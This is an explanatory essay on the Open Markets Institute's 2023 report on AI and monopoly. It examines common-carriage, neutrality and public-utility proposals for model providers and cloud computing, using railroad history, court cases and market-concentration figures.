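# The Open Markets Institute's 2023 report on AI and monopoly

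## The report and the case it makes

*AI in the Public Interest: Confronting the Monopoly Threat* argues that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and a few other companies already control what AI developers need, and that governments can deal with this largely through existing laws. The Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly think tank in Washington and Brussels, published the policy report with its Center for Journalism and Liberty on 15 November 2023. Barry Lynn, the institute's executive director, wrote it with Max von Thun, the institute's director for Europe, and Karina Montoya, a reporter at the Center.

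The institute presented the report the same day at a Washington conference it held with the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. According to the organisers' record of the event, *AI and the Public Interest*, the speakers included officials from both federal agencies that enforce antitrust law: Alvaro Bedoya, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Doha Mekki of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division.

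### The AI stack

The AI stack is the set of layers on which an AI product depends. Chips are the bottom layer. The next is the cloud, the computing power and storage that companies rent over the internet. Developers use rented computers and large stores of data to train foundation models, which are large models they can use to build many products. Products such as chatbots and search assistants form the top layer. A start-up that sells an AI tutor doesn't have to make chips, but it relies on companies lower in the stack that do.

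*The AI Supply Chain* (Iyer, 2023) gives the report's figures for the lower layers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft hold more than two-thirds of a cloud market with $600 billion in annual revenue. Nvidia has a "near monopoly" on designing the chips that train large models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC, which has 90% of its market, manufactures them. Nvidia and TSMC are not among the platform companies that the institute mostly writes about. But Amazon, Google and Meta were developing their own chips, which extends their control at Nvidia's expense.

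Others had already described the stack in this way. In May 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, wrote in the *New York Times* that a handful of powerful businesses controlled AI's raw materials (Fortune, 2023). That October, law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2023) examined each layer and concluded that parts of the stack were already monopolies or oligopolies.

### Two ideas of what antitrust is for

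The institute belongs to the neo-Brandeisian school of antitrust, which treats concentrated private power as a threat to democracy and liberty as well as to prices. The school is named after Louis Brandeis, an early twentieth-century Supreme Court justice, and bases its case on an older reading of American law. IWM's *The Time to Democratize Our Digital Future Has Come* traces that reading from Senator John Sherman, after whom the 1890 antitrust act is named, through the breakups of Standard Oil and AT&T, and dates its decline to the 1970s.

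The consumer-welfare standard replaced it. Under this test, a merger or business practice is unlawful only if it harms consumers through higher prices, lower output, worse quality or less innovation. The idea came from the Chicago school of economics, which the Federation of American Scientists partly blames for a long decline in enforcement, during which the agencies lost staff and let more mergers through.

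Suppose a cloud provider invests in a promising AI developer and also supplies its computers. The developer's chatbot may be free and may improve. Under the consumer-welfare standard, an enforcer has to show that the deal will make prices, quality or innovation worse than they would otherwise be, which is hard in a market a year old. A neo-Brandeisian would also ask whether the developer could still say no to the provider. In remarks at the conference that Iyer quotes, Mekki made the related point that people who think of competition as it worked in "smokestack industries" will miss harms on platforms and in labour markets, where damage can begin at lower levels of market power.

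Defenders of the standard worry instead about unwarranted enforcement. Marar (2024) wants enforcement to rest on cost-benefit analysis and warns that misguided cases can stifle innovation and deter investment in research. The International Center for Law & Economics called it "deeply troubling" that enforcers, including Khan, were preparing to act against competitive failures in generative AI that they had presumed but not shown. Much of the disagreement is about what an agency should do while the evidence is incomplete. Neo-Brandeisians think acting too late does more harm than acting too soon, because a gatekeeper (a company that others must go through to reach customers, information or an essential input) is hard to dislodge once established. Their critics disagree, arguing that nobody can yet tell which companies' leads will last.

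### From cloud computing to democracy

Lynn, von Thun and Montoya begin with the companies that own computing infrastructure. These companies often sell it to their own competitors, so they set those competitors' costs and can see, to some extent, which of them are growing. Price (2023), in *Allowing big tech to monopolize AI is risky business*, summarises their conclusion that the owners can identify and suppress potential rivals and steer everything downstream to suit themselves. The owners also have an advantage in reaching users, whom a start-up still has to find even if its model is better. Tech Policy Press' *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate* points to Microsoft, which put OpenAI's technology into its office software, and to Google, which built generative AI into search.

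A large company can also absorb a developer instead of suppressing it, and the institute accuses the largest companies of "aggressively co-opting other actors". On 17 November, within two days of the report's release, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing, offered Altman a job, and Iyer wrote that Microsoft may have effectively "acquired" the company. The board then reinstated Altman. The episode is better evidence that OpenAI depended on Microsoft than that Microsoft absorbed it, since Microsoft could quickly offer OpenAI's leaders jobs but did not take over the company.

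The longer record is also mixed. The AI Now Institute (2025) found that the leading firms had hardly changed since 2023. But the Open Markets Institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the corporations now leading AI, along with Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The prediction that power would stay concentrated has held up well, but less so the prediction that the old monopolies would hold it, though both newcomers have taken large investments from cloud providers.

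Economists also have an explanation for concentration that doesn't depend on misconduct. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply at lower total cost than two or more firms can. Training a model is very expensive, while serving one more customer is cheap. If this is right, the industry could concentrate again even if enforcers undid every deal in it. Vipra and Korinek still want antitrust authorities to keep the market open to challengers and to stop a monopoly in models from spreading into the businesses that use them. They also see open-source models as a partial check.

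The next step links market power to public harm. Most of the harms in the report are older than generative AI, and the claim is that AI makes them worse:

- Platforms that stand between the public and the press can make trustworthy information harder to find, while news organisations decline and creative workers lose pay.
- Generative AI lets propagandists tailor messages to individuals, and the platforms' reach carries those messages further.
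- Companies that profit from screen time can customise content more closely, which feeds addiction and surveillance advertising.
- Employers can watch their workers more closely.
- Owners of app stores and online marketplaces can extract higher fees from sellers and dictate their terms.
- Failures and attacks do more damage when businesses and governments all rely on the same infrastructure.
- Inaccurate machine-written content lowers the quality of services that people depend on.

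Some of these harms depend on monopoly more than others. Marketplaces can charge excessive fees because sellers have nowhere else to go, but anyone with a capable open model can produce propaganda, and ten competing social networks that all relied on advertising would all have reason to reward screen time. More competition would reduce each platform's reach without changing what it gets paid for, so a break-up alone would leave some of these harms unaddressed.

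The Open Markets Institute proposes competition policy as the remedy. It says governments should use existing laws first and create new laws or agencies only where strictly necessary. Because regulators have limited resources, they should also rank their goals, with threats to individual liberty and democratic institutions at the top. An agency that followed this ranking would presumably take up a case about a platform's control over news before one about overcharging for storage. The ranking is hard to apply because economists have methods for estimating an overcharge, but no comparable method exists for measuring damage to democratic institutions.

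### The complaint about the 2023 debate

Much of the public argument about AI in 2023 was about whether future systems might destroy humanity. Lynn and his co-authors wanted to move existing corporate power to "the forefront of the debate", and said that people had largely discussed AI and monopoly separately. On a conference panel about industry narratives, the law professor Tim Wu, the columnist Rana Foroohar and the computer scientist Laura Edelson urged policymakers to make AI better and safer now and to stop dwelling on "Terminator scenarios", according to the institute's account, *Our First Event on AI Brought Together Policy Experts, Journalists, Creators*. Mekki told the conference audience to watch for companies that welcome any regulation except antitrust.

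Later events gave the suspicion some support. In *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, the AI Now Institute recalls that Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", and that fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against what AI Now calls a minor safety provision. This is fair evidence that the industry's enthusiasm for rules was shallow, but poor evidence about the dangers themselves, which are no smaller because a company once found it useful to talk about them. People who fear very capable AI also have good reason to care how few companies own it.

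### The eight recommendations

The Open Markets Institute sets out five of the recommendations in its own summary, and Price gives the other three in looser words. Governments should:

- ban all discrimination by gatekeeper platforms in the essential services they provide;
- recognise cloud computing as essential infrastructure, separate it from the largest gatekeepers, and regulate it as a public utility;
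- treat the data that large platforms collect as providers of essential services as public in nature, and set up a public-interest regime for access to it;
- reverse the mergers, investments and partnerships through which gatekeepers try to control AI, and block similar deals in future;
- enforce copyright aggressively against gatekeepers that misuse the work of authors, creators and independent publishers;
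- examine the security risks that dominant companies create, and reduce them;
- protect workers and contractors from online deception and exploitation;
- make competition and privacy enforcers work closely together.

The proposals on discrimination, the cloud, data and deals are modeled on the law of carriers, utilities and trusts. The others draw on different bodies of law.

Developers copy huge quantities of text, images and music to train their models. Copyright owners say this requires permission, while developers in the United States usually answer that it is fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Market power weakens the owners' position, since a newspaper that depends on Google for readers cannot easily refuse to let Google's AI use its articles. Ashley Irwin, president of the Society of Composers & Lyricists, told the conference that artists were owed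 consent, credit and compensation. The institute aims its proposal at gatekeepers, but a court ruling that training requires a licence would also bind start-ups, which can afford licences less easily than Google can. Participants in a Justice Department workshop on AI also spoke of a need to balance creators' rights against access to training data. Copyright is the one point on which the institute and one of its opponents agree. Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy*, finds little basis for antitrust intervention in generative AI but a strong case for enforcing intellectual property rights.

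The case for the security review is that if hospitals, banks and ministries all run on three clouds, a fault or an attack at one provider reaches all its customers at once. A review would have to weigh this risk against the better protection that a large company can afford, so it might not always favour dispersal. The institute has since developed the idea in *Engineering the Cloud Commons*, which treats the cloud as a single integrated system that governments should regulate for resilience as well as openness.

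The concern for workers is that employers use AI to monitor them and make decisions about them. Bedoya listed hiring, firing and pay among the automated decisions that most worried him. Privacy and employment law cover some of this, but antitrust law is also relevant, because an employer with few competitors for its workers can impose surveillance or low pay that would otherwise make them leave. Christy Hoffman, head of the international union federation UNI Global Union, put more weight on collective bargaining than on regulators.

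Competition and privacy enforcers need to cooperate because their remedies can conflict. Ordering a dominant company to share its data with rivals helps competition but may expose the people the data describes. A strict privacy rule can protect privacy but weaken competition if it stops data from moving between companies while letting a dominant company combine everything it collects across its own services. Von Thun's suggestion at the conference to limit how AI companies use data across the services they own would serve both competition and privacy.

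### Reception and later use

The report's first readers were people already inclined to agree with it. Julia Angwin, who had spoken at the conference, cited it in the *New York Times* during the OpenAI crisis as a guide to "taking back the power of computation on behalf of the public". Price wrote for Digital Content Next, a trade association of publishers with an interest in copyright enforcement. On 4 December the Tech Oversight Project (2023) published a letter in which advocates cited the report and asked the White House to explore structural separation, non-discrimination rules and public options.

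The following spring, a group led by Senator Chuck Schumer released a roadmap for AI policy that proposed $32 billion in public spending. In *Senator Schumer's New AI Roadmap Falls Short*, Lynn objected that the money could end up with the corporations that had enclosed the technology. Lynn accepted that public investment "could help us create alternatives", but held that antimonopoly law had to be used to restructure the companies and regulate their behaviour. Lynn called on Congress to ignore most of the senators' recommendations and cited the 2023 report as the better plan.

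The institute has kept to that plan since. Its 2024 report with Mozilla, *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, again urged governments to use competition policy before a few giants could dominate the field, and a later brief, *AI and Market Concentration*, repeated the call to regulate the cloud as a utility. As of 2026, the institute runs an Applied AI Project in two parts. One covers AI as a whole and includes a plan to break the stack's chokepoints, along with rules on non-discrimination, transparency, liability and interoperability (the ability of different companies' systems to work together). The other covers individual sectors, with projects on the cloud, journalism and AI agents. In its work on agents, the institute has a new worry, that advertising inside AI services will increase the manipulation of users. The institute still models its proposals on the regulation of railroads,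 telecommunications and utilities.

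## Common carriage: equal service from platforms and model providers

### The railroad rule

A common carrier is a business that must by law serve everyone on reasonable terms, without unjust discrimination. The 2023 report includes a short history of this duty. Lynn had made the same argument in full six months earlier in *Autocracy, Automatic?*, his testimony to the Senate's antitrust subcommittee on 3 May 2023 (the cover misprints the year as 2022).

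The duty of common carriage is older than railroads. Seventeenth-century English legal writers held that the owner of a ferry had to run it "at due times" and take "but a reasonable toll", because the public depended on it. A carrier must charge all customers the same rate for the same service, but it may charge more for a long journey than a short one, or more for furniture than for gravel.

After the Civil War, American railroads routinely charged some customers less than others, often through secret rebates. When a railroad returned to one oil refiner 40 cents of every dollar it paid in freight, a competitor in the same town could run a better refinery and still lose. Arthur Hadley, a Yale professor whose 1885 book helped guide Congress, considered discrimination between individuals the worst abuse in railroad management. He argued that trade could adjust to almost any general schedule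 of rates, but not to different treatment of two people in the same circumstances, and that most of the favours went to the strong.

The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required railroads to publish their rates and banned unreasonable charges, unequal charges for like service, and undue preferences. Publication mattered because shippers could not contest rebates they did not know about. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to enforce the law. Until the 1970s, as Buck explains in *Railroad Regulation Reinterpreted* (2025), the commission required railroads to keep their prices public and serve anyone who made a reasonable request. The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 extended the rules to telegraph, telephone and wireless companies, and in 1934 Congress transferred regulation of those companies to the new Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

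Lynn regards the 1887 law as the real foundation of American competition policy, and the Sherman Act as "more of an addendum" aimed at companies that had grown on the railroads' favours. Lynn traces the trouble to Robert Bork of the Chicago school, who advised antitrust enforcers to ignore price discrimination. Lynn calls Bork's position "unsupported", though the testimony quotes an argument for it, that a monopolist able to charge different prices is more likely to increase its output. If a service costs $2 to supply, and one customer would pay $10 and another $5, a monopolist limited to a single price earns most by charging $10 and losing the second customer. With two prices, it serves both. Bork is right about output in a case like this, but the monopolist keeps the whole gain, and the example leaves out customers who compete with each other, who were Hadley's main concern.

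People still disagree about how well the old rules worked. In 2019 Christine Wilson, then a member of the FTC, warned that non-discrimination rules for technology companies would repeat the "misadventures" of mid-century transport regulation. Congress dismantled much of that system in the 1970s and 1980s, after the railroads got into serious financial and operational trouble, and nearly all evaluations of deregulation are favorable. Buck disagrees, pointing out that the largest railroads returned almost $270 billion to shareholders between 2010 and 2023 while shippers, workers and small towns got worse treatment. Neither side's evidence isolates the effect of the non-discrimination rule, because the Interstate Commerce Commission also regulated how much railroads charged and whether they could close lines. The duty to serve survived deregulation in a weaker form.

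### A ban on "all discrimination"

The Open Markets Institute proposes a ban on "all discrimination" by gatekeepers, which would protect individuals as well as businesses. At the conference where the institute released the report, Lynn said that this policy should come first and lay the groundwork for other antimonopoly measures. The institute says it called for similar duties on dominant suppliers of computing power and other AI inputs in its 2024 report with Mozilla.

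For businesses, the proposal resembles the railroad rule. For example, Amazon could not rank its own goods above a competitor's. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a Senate bill that never became law, would have imposed much the same rule on the largest platforms. Lynn supported it but thought it insufficient, because it left platforms free to manipulate what people read.

The institute's version is much broader than equal access for competitors because it extends to individuals. A platform can set a separate price, ranking or feed for every user. Lynn traces the idea to a 2002 paper, co-written by the economist Hal Varian, about sellers who base each customer's price on past purchases. Google hired Varian the same year. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, told the institute's conference that using personal data to keep people on a platform is itself a form of discrimination. The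 institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* raises a newer concern, that an AI agent buying an airline ticket may have better information than the airline about what its user would pay.

The old common carriage rule of equal treatment in like circumstances suits personalised prices fairly well, since two people buying the same seat on the same flight are in like circumstances. It mostly doesn't suit personalised content, because people in different cities who search for a pharmacy should get different results, and a good chatbot tutor wouldn't give every pupil the same explanation. Equal treatment also doesn't rule out manipulation, since a platform could use the same addictive design on everyone. A duty to act in the user's interest, like the one a lawyer owes a client, would address that harm more directly.

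The word "all" also goes further than the precedent. Congress banned unjust discrimination in 1887 and left the commission to decide which differences in treatment were unjust. A modern law would need a similar qualification, and most of the argument would be about what that qualification covers.

### Who counts as a carrier

A legislature can name the businesses that owe a duty of equal service, as Congress did with railroads. Without a statute, a court needs a test to identify them. In a 2021 opinion, Justice Clarence Thomas noted that some scholars require substantial market power, while others ask only whether a business holds itself out as open to the public. The Supreme Court had suggested much earlier that a business could owe such duties once it had become a matter of public concern.

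These tests lead to different results for AI. A company of any size holds itself out to the public if it sells access to its model to anyone with a payment card. A market-power test would cover only a few developers, perhaps different ones each year. A public-concern test could cover almost anything that people come to rely on.

One way to understand the disagreement is that carriage law has imposed duties on two grounds. The first is that a business offers its service to the public. An innkeeper who opened a house to travellers owed any of them a room, even in a town with ten inns. The second is monopoly, which supports heavier duties, including price controls, because customers have nowhere else to go. On this account, a small model developer might owe equal service, but only a gatekeeper would owe reasonable rates.

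*Uncommon Carriage* (Reid 2024) doubts that any such scheme will be coherent. Reid argues that no general law of common carriage exists, only separate regimes for telephones, cable, broadcasting and internet access, each shaped by its own technology and politics. Reid would ask separately whether a company is a carrier, which duties it should owe, and whether those duties violate the First Amendment. This argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants a judge to declare that Google is already a common carrier. It matters less to someone asking Congress for a new law, though the First Amendment would still apply.

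The Supreme Court took up the constitutional question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws limiting how social media companies could remove or demote users' posts. The Fifth Circuit had upheld the Texas law, with one judge relying heavily on common carriage, while the Eleventh Circuit had held that platforms "aren't common carriers". The Supreme Court set aside both decisions and sent the cases back because neither court had considered the full range of services the laws covered. It did not decide whether platforms are common carriers. The majority did explain that a company makes protected expressive choices when it selects and ranks posts by its own standards, but left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A rule requiring equal treatment in search results or chatbot answers would therefore face a serious constitutional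 challenge. A rule about which companies may buy access to a model would be easier to defend, because selling access to a business involves much less editorial judgement.

Net neutrality, the rule that internet providers may not block or slow lawful traffic, failed for a different reason. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit struck down the FCC's rules, holding that broadband is an information service. The Communications Act lets the FCC impose carrier duties only on telecommunications services. That August, supporters of the rules said they would not go to the Supreme Court, which left the ruling in place. If a broadband connection is an information service, a model that composes text almost certainly is too, so the FCC could hardly make AI developers carriers under the current statute. The court did not hold that neutrality itself was unlawful, however, and California still has its own net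 neutrality law, which the Ninth Circuit let stand in 2022.

In June 2021 Ohio's attorney general sued to have Google Search declared a common carrier under state common law, which would have stopped Google from favouring its own products in search results without a new statute. A county judge refused to dismiss the claim in May 2022, but decided only that Ohio had alleged enough to continue, not that Google was a carrier. The claim is awkward because a search engine's whole service consists of putting some websites ahead of others, whereas a railroad takes a parcel where the sender wants it to go.

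### Neutral model providers

Selling access to a foundation model resembles common carriage more than search does. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan 2026), a proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, would bar developers from unjustly discriminating among similarly situated customers in price, speed, quality or access. The rule would apply to any developer that sells access through an API, the connection other companies' software uses to send requests to the model. A developer's own products would count as customers. The proposal's sample bill borrows its central wording from the part of the Communications Act that governed telephone companies. The bill would also forbid charges for switching to another model, stop developers from using a customer's confidential information to compete with that customer, and require developers to publish their prices and their policies on refusing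 service.

Ramzanali and Rajan cite the FCC's 2024 net neutrality order as one of their precedents without mentioning that the Sixth Circuit had struck it down a year before they published. The omission weakens their argument only slightly, because they mainly want Congress to pass a new law.

Their case study is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool ran largely on Anthropic's Claude models. By April 2025 Windsurf had annualised revenue of $100 million, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for about $3 billion. Less than a month after press reports of a deal, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would end the company's direct access to some Claude models within five days. A spokesperson cited the need to save capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also sold its own coding tool, Claude Code.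 Some frustrated users left Windsurf for competitors. OpenAI never completed the purchase. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and another coding company, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf.

Ramzanali and Rajan conclude that their rule would have stopped Anthropic, but that depends on whether a customer about to join Anthropic's main competitor is "similarly situated" to one that isn't. Railroad precedent gives Anthropic some support. Express companies forwarded parcels on other companies' trains, and the Supreme Court held in the *Express Cases* (1886) that railroads had no common-law duty to carry every express company. Windsurf depended on Claude much as these companies depended on railroads. To settle the matter, a neutrality law would have to address cases like Windsurf's explicitly.

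The episode is better evidence of a conflict of interest than of monopoly. Windsurf survived, and later offered more than 20 models from several developers, with one based on Claude as the default. The market has also been unstable. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimates that OpenAI's share of spending on model access fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27% in 2025, when Anthropic led with 40%. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a series of short-lived leaders may do more harm than one lasting monopolist, because small leads compound quickly when technology changes fast, and a first mover can turn one into durable control. OpenAI's early lead has not given it such control so far. The sample bill has no threshold for market power, so it would hold a new developer to the same rules as Google.

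Suppose a company called Meridian sells its model to two coding tools, Ash and Birch, and owns Birch. Under the rule, Meridian would break the law if both tools bought the same service and it answered Birch's requests in one second and Ash's in four. It could sell a slower service at a lower price, as long as Ash could choose the faster one on the same terms as Birch. It could not give Birch priority during a shortage of computing power.

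A discount for large orders would be lawful if Meridian published it and both tools could realistically earn it. If Meridian set the threshold just above Ash's usual volume and just below Birch's, the discount would be an undue preference. The Interstate Commerce Commission made a similar distinction in its early years. It accepted lower rates for a full carload but not discounts for annual tonnage that only the largest shippers could reach.

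Meridian could also refuse to serve Ash if criminals were using Ash's tool to write malicious software. Ramzanali and Rajan clearly mean to permit such refusals, but their sample bill is badly drafted. Read literally, its clause on malicious activity only relieves developers of any duty to guard against such activity. If Birch had the same weakness and kept its access, a court would have good reason to suspect that Meridian was using safety as a pretext.

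Identical terms might not protect Ash. If Meridian charges both tools $20 a month per user for a model that costs $5 to run, and each tool has $8 of other costs, Ash must charge at least $28 to break even. Birch can charge $15 because its $20 goes to Meridian, its parent, and the group still makes $2. Meridian would earn more by selling to Ash, but it might accept the lower profit for a while to drive Ash out. Only controlling the price itself or banning Meridian from owning Birch would reliably prevent this.

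### The right to refuse dangerous goods

A duty to serve becomes harder to defend when the developer thinks a model is too dangerous for general sale. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for access to Mythos.

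Under the sample bill, Anthropic could argue that an established hospital laboratory and an unknown start-up are not similarly situated. It would have a harder time defending its decision if it approved one security company and turned away another that was equally careful but competed with Anthropic.

Carriers have an old but limited right to refuse dangerous goods. American railroads generally have to carry hazardous materials that meet federal safety rules, even if they would rather not take the risk. In 2009 the railroads' regulator told Union Pacific that it had to quote rates for long-distance shipments of chlorine, which the company had declined to carry partly because of the danger to cities on the route. Public officials decide what is too dangerous for railroads to carry. The United States has no comparable code for access to AI models, so Anthropic writes its own rules for access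 to its models.

The comparison also fails because a railroad carries a dangerous chemical that someone else produced, whereas Anthropic produces the model it supplies. Anthropic is therefore closer to the chemical manufacturer, which has no general duty to sell to everyone and so needs no special right to refuse. The railroad's old right to refuse doesn't settle whether Anthropic may restrict Mythos, and any law that imposed a duty to serve would need its own exception. That exception would have to cover refusals based on what a model can do, before anyone has misused it. The sample bill's language about malicious activity and security incidents doesn't clearly cover such refusals. To keep developers from using the exception against competitors, Congress could require them to publish their approval criteria, apply the same criteria to their own products, and let rejected applicants appeal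 to someone outside the company.

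## Public utility law: regulating and separating the cloud

### Why one supplier can be cheaper than two

Public utility regulation is public oversight of an essential service's prices, quality, access and duty to serve. In the United States, state commissions apply it to companies that supply electricity, gas and water. It overlaps with common carriage, but commissions usually control prices more closely, because a company with no competitors could treat all its customers equally and still overcharge them.

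The usual economic reason for public utility regulation is natural monopoly, where one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several. Suppose a town's water network costs $100 a year to run however much water flows through it, plus $1 for each unit of water. One company can supply 100 units for $200. Two companies that each build a network and supply 50 units spend $150 apiece, or $300 in total, for the same amount of water.

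Competition can't hold the price down for long in this town. Two rival companies would have reason to undercut each other until the price approached 1, the cost of supplying one more unit of water. At that price, neither could pay for its network, so one would fail or they would merge. The survivor could then charge 5, and few investors would build a second network knowing that the first company could drop its price to 2 the day they opened. So a regulator lets one company keep the market and caps its price at 2, which covers the cost of the network and the water.

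A company whose price is capped can still raise its profit by neglecting its pipes or by refusing to connect a house at the end of a long road, so commissions also set quality standards and require the company to serve its whole territory. They usually calculate the price from the company's accounts. If a utility spends 60 a year on operations and 20 on replacing worn-out equipment, and the commission allows a 5% return on the 400 it has invested, it may collect 100 a year from its customers. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out that this method gives utilities a reason to invest too much, because their profit depends on their capital.

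### Keeping railroads out of the coal business

Structural separation forbids the owner of an essential facility from also owning businesses that compete with its customers. Congress imposed it on railroads in the Hepburn Act of 1906. The act's "commodities clause" barred a railroad from carrying across state lines goods that it had produced or owned, except timber and the railroad's own supplies. The clause mainly targeted railroads that owned anthracite coal mines in Pennsylvania.

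Equal freight rates did little for an independent mine on one of these lines, because the railroad's own mine paid its freight to its parent company and the money stayed within the same business. For the same reason, identical terms might not protect the coding tool Ash from Meridian. Separation removes the motive for favouritism, so a regulator doesn't have to catch each instance of it.

The Supreme Court soon narrowed the clause. It ruled in 1909 that a railroad could carry the coal of a mining company in which it only held shares, which let railroads keep their mines by moving them into subsidiaries. The Court later struck down some arrangements in which the subsidiary had no real independence. A separation law for the cloud would have to define how much shareholding or control it prohibits, especially since cloud providers tend to invest in AI developers without buying them outright.

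### The plan for the cloud

The Open Markets Institute's 2023 report covered separating and regulating the cloud in a single recommendation. *Engineering the Cloud Commons*, which Max von Thun and Claire Lavin wrote for the institute in May 2025, expands this into a three-part plan, according to the institute's announcement.

The first is a dedicated regulator. It would audit and stress-test cloud providers, make them report on their environmental effects, and require their systems to work together and let customers move their data to other providers. It would also make them serve all customers on fair, transparent and non-discriminatory terms. The second is divestiture. The dominant technology companies would have to spin off their cloud businesses as independent companies. The third is public money. Governments would move some of their spending away from the three largest providers and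 pay for "public compute" to hold sensitive public data and serve researchers, non-profits and start-ups. The institute doesn't want the state to replace private companies as the main cloud supplier.

Price control, the part of utility law that follows most directly from natural monopoly, is the least settled part of the proposal. The institute's announcement doesn't mention it, though a column in The Nation (2025) describes the plan as including rate regulation. Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, a blueprint from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator with a sample bill attached, has no separate proposal for it. The blueprint's six proposals are structural separation, neutrality, data portability and interoperability, and three security measures: designation of the cloud as critical infrastructure, limits on ownership by foreign adversaries, and a duty on providers to know who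 their customers are. Ramzanali objects to cloud pricing mainly because large customers negotiate private discounts. Publishing prices would address that complaint, as it did with railroad rebates, without a commission setting any price.

Narechania and Sitaraman's antimonopoly paper treats utility rules as one set of tools for the whole AI stack, alongside industrial policy and public options (government-run services that compete with private ones). They would consider separating layers of the stack, so that a company selling cloud services couldn't also sell models or applications that run on them.

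This is a different separation from the institute's. If Amazon sold off Amazon Web Services (AWS), the new company would have no reason to favour Amazon's shop. But AWS also develops its own AI models, and it would still compete with the model developers that rent its computers unless the law barred it from that business too. The commodities clause imposed that kind of bar by restricting what a railroad could carry for itself. Separation by layer would therefore help AI developers more, while divestiture would do more for a retailer that has to run its website on a competitor's computers. A thorough reform might need both, which would cost more because Google's search engine, models and cloud share data centres and specially designed chips.

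The institute's later brief on European policy, *Taming the Hyperscalers*, leaves room for a milder version by recommending a move towards "full ownership (or functional) separation". Under functional separation, the parent keeps the business but must run it at arm's length. Britain did this with BT, whose Openreach division has run the local telephone network since 2006 and must give rival telecoms companies the same service it gives BT's own retail business. Because the parent still gets the division's profits, a regulator has to keep monitoring compliance.

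Another proposal, from Nie, Skeadas and colleagues (2025) in *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*, is to start with the states, whose utility commissions could enforce transparent pricing, non-discrimination and interoperability. Railroad history gives a reason to doubt that states could do this. In 1886 the Supreme Court held in the *Wabash* case that Illinois couldn't regulate charges on journeys that crossed its borders, and Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act the next year. Most cloud traffic would raise the same problem, since a firm in Ohio may run its software in Virginia for customers in all fifty states.

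### What the market shares measure

In the first quarter of 2026, AWS had 28% of the world market for cloud infrastructure, Microsoft's Azure 21% and Google Cloud 14%, according to Statista figures in El Folio's *La UE pone bajo vigilancia la nube de Amazon y Microsoft* (2026). Their combined 63% is slightly below the two-thirds that Ramzanali gives, based on data for the end of 2023.

These shares measure revenue from rented computing power and storage and from the basic tools for building software on them. They exclude finished software, such as online word processors, and the computers that companies own and run themselves. The common claim that three companies hold two-thirds of a $600 billion market therefore combines two different markets. Ramzanali's revenue figure of $632 billion for 2023 uses a broader definition of the cloud that includes finished software. Synergy Research Group,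 the source of the two-thirds figure, put infrastructure revenue that year at about $270 billion. The institute also uses the two-thirds figure as a measure of capacity, although it measures only revenue.

American antitrust agencies measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. The three leaders contribute 784, 441 and 196, a total of 1,421, and the many small providers add little. The agencies call a market highly concentrated when the total exceeds 1,800, so the world cloud market is below the threshold. National markets can be more concentrated. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) estimated that Amazon and Microsoft each received between 30% and 40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure. Even at 30% each, the two companies alone would contribute 1,800.

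Market concentration alone doesn't justify utility regulation. Ramzanali compares the cloud with fixed broadband, where the top three American providers have 68% of the market, and with passenger airlines, where the top three have 63%. But Congress stopped regulating airfares in 1978, and few people now want it to resume.

### Does the analogy fit?

Nie and colleagues argue partly from scale, since a single very large data centre can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But a natural monopoly matters only if the fixed cost is large relative to the market. If the town in the water example wanted 10,000 units instead of 100, one company would spend 10,100 and two would spend 10,200 between them, so a second network would add only 1% to the bill. The cloud is more like this larger town, because its customers spend enough to support at least three very large providers, each running many data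 centres. Scale helps explain why there are so few providers, but it is not a strong reason to want only one.

Switching costs are better evidence. A company that has built its software with one provider's tools may have to rewrite much of it before it can leave. Suppose it pays $1 million a year and a competitor offers the same service for $900,000, but moving would cost $400,000. The company would need four years to recover that expense, so many managers would stay, and the current provider can overcharge by a similar amount without losing the customer. The CMA found that fewer than 1% of British customers switch provider in a year. It also found that Amazon and Microsoft had earned returns well above their cost of capital for several years. Low switching could mean that customers are satisfied, but such returns are harder to explain in a fully competitive market.

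Conflicts of interest are common too. Ramzanali describes the big providers' parent companies as suppliers to, customers of, competitors with and investors in the same businesses. This is the coal-mine problem, and it doesn't depend on natural monopoly. Even with three providers, each has a motive to favour its own products as long as customers can't easily leave.

The institute also cites outages to support its case. Its main example is a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024 and, by the institute's account, caused more than $5 billion of damage. This is a poor example because the faulty software ran on customers' own machines as well as in the cloud. The AWS failure of 20 October 2025 is a better one, since a fault in one group of data centres in Virginia disrupted banks, messaging apps and government services in several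 countries. Divestiture wouldn't have prevented it, because an independent AWS would have had the same data centres and customers. Resilience standards, stress tests and spare capacity with another provider might have limited the damage, and these belong to the regulatory half of the plan.

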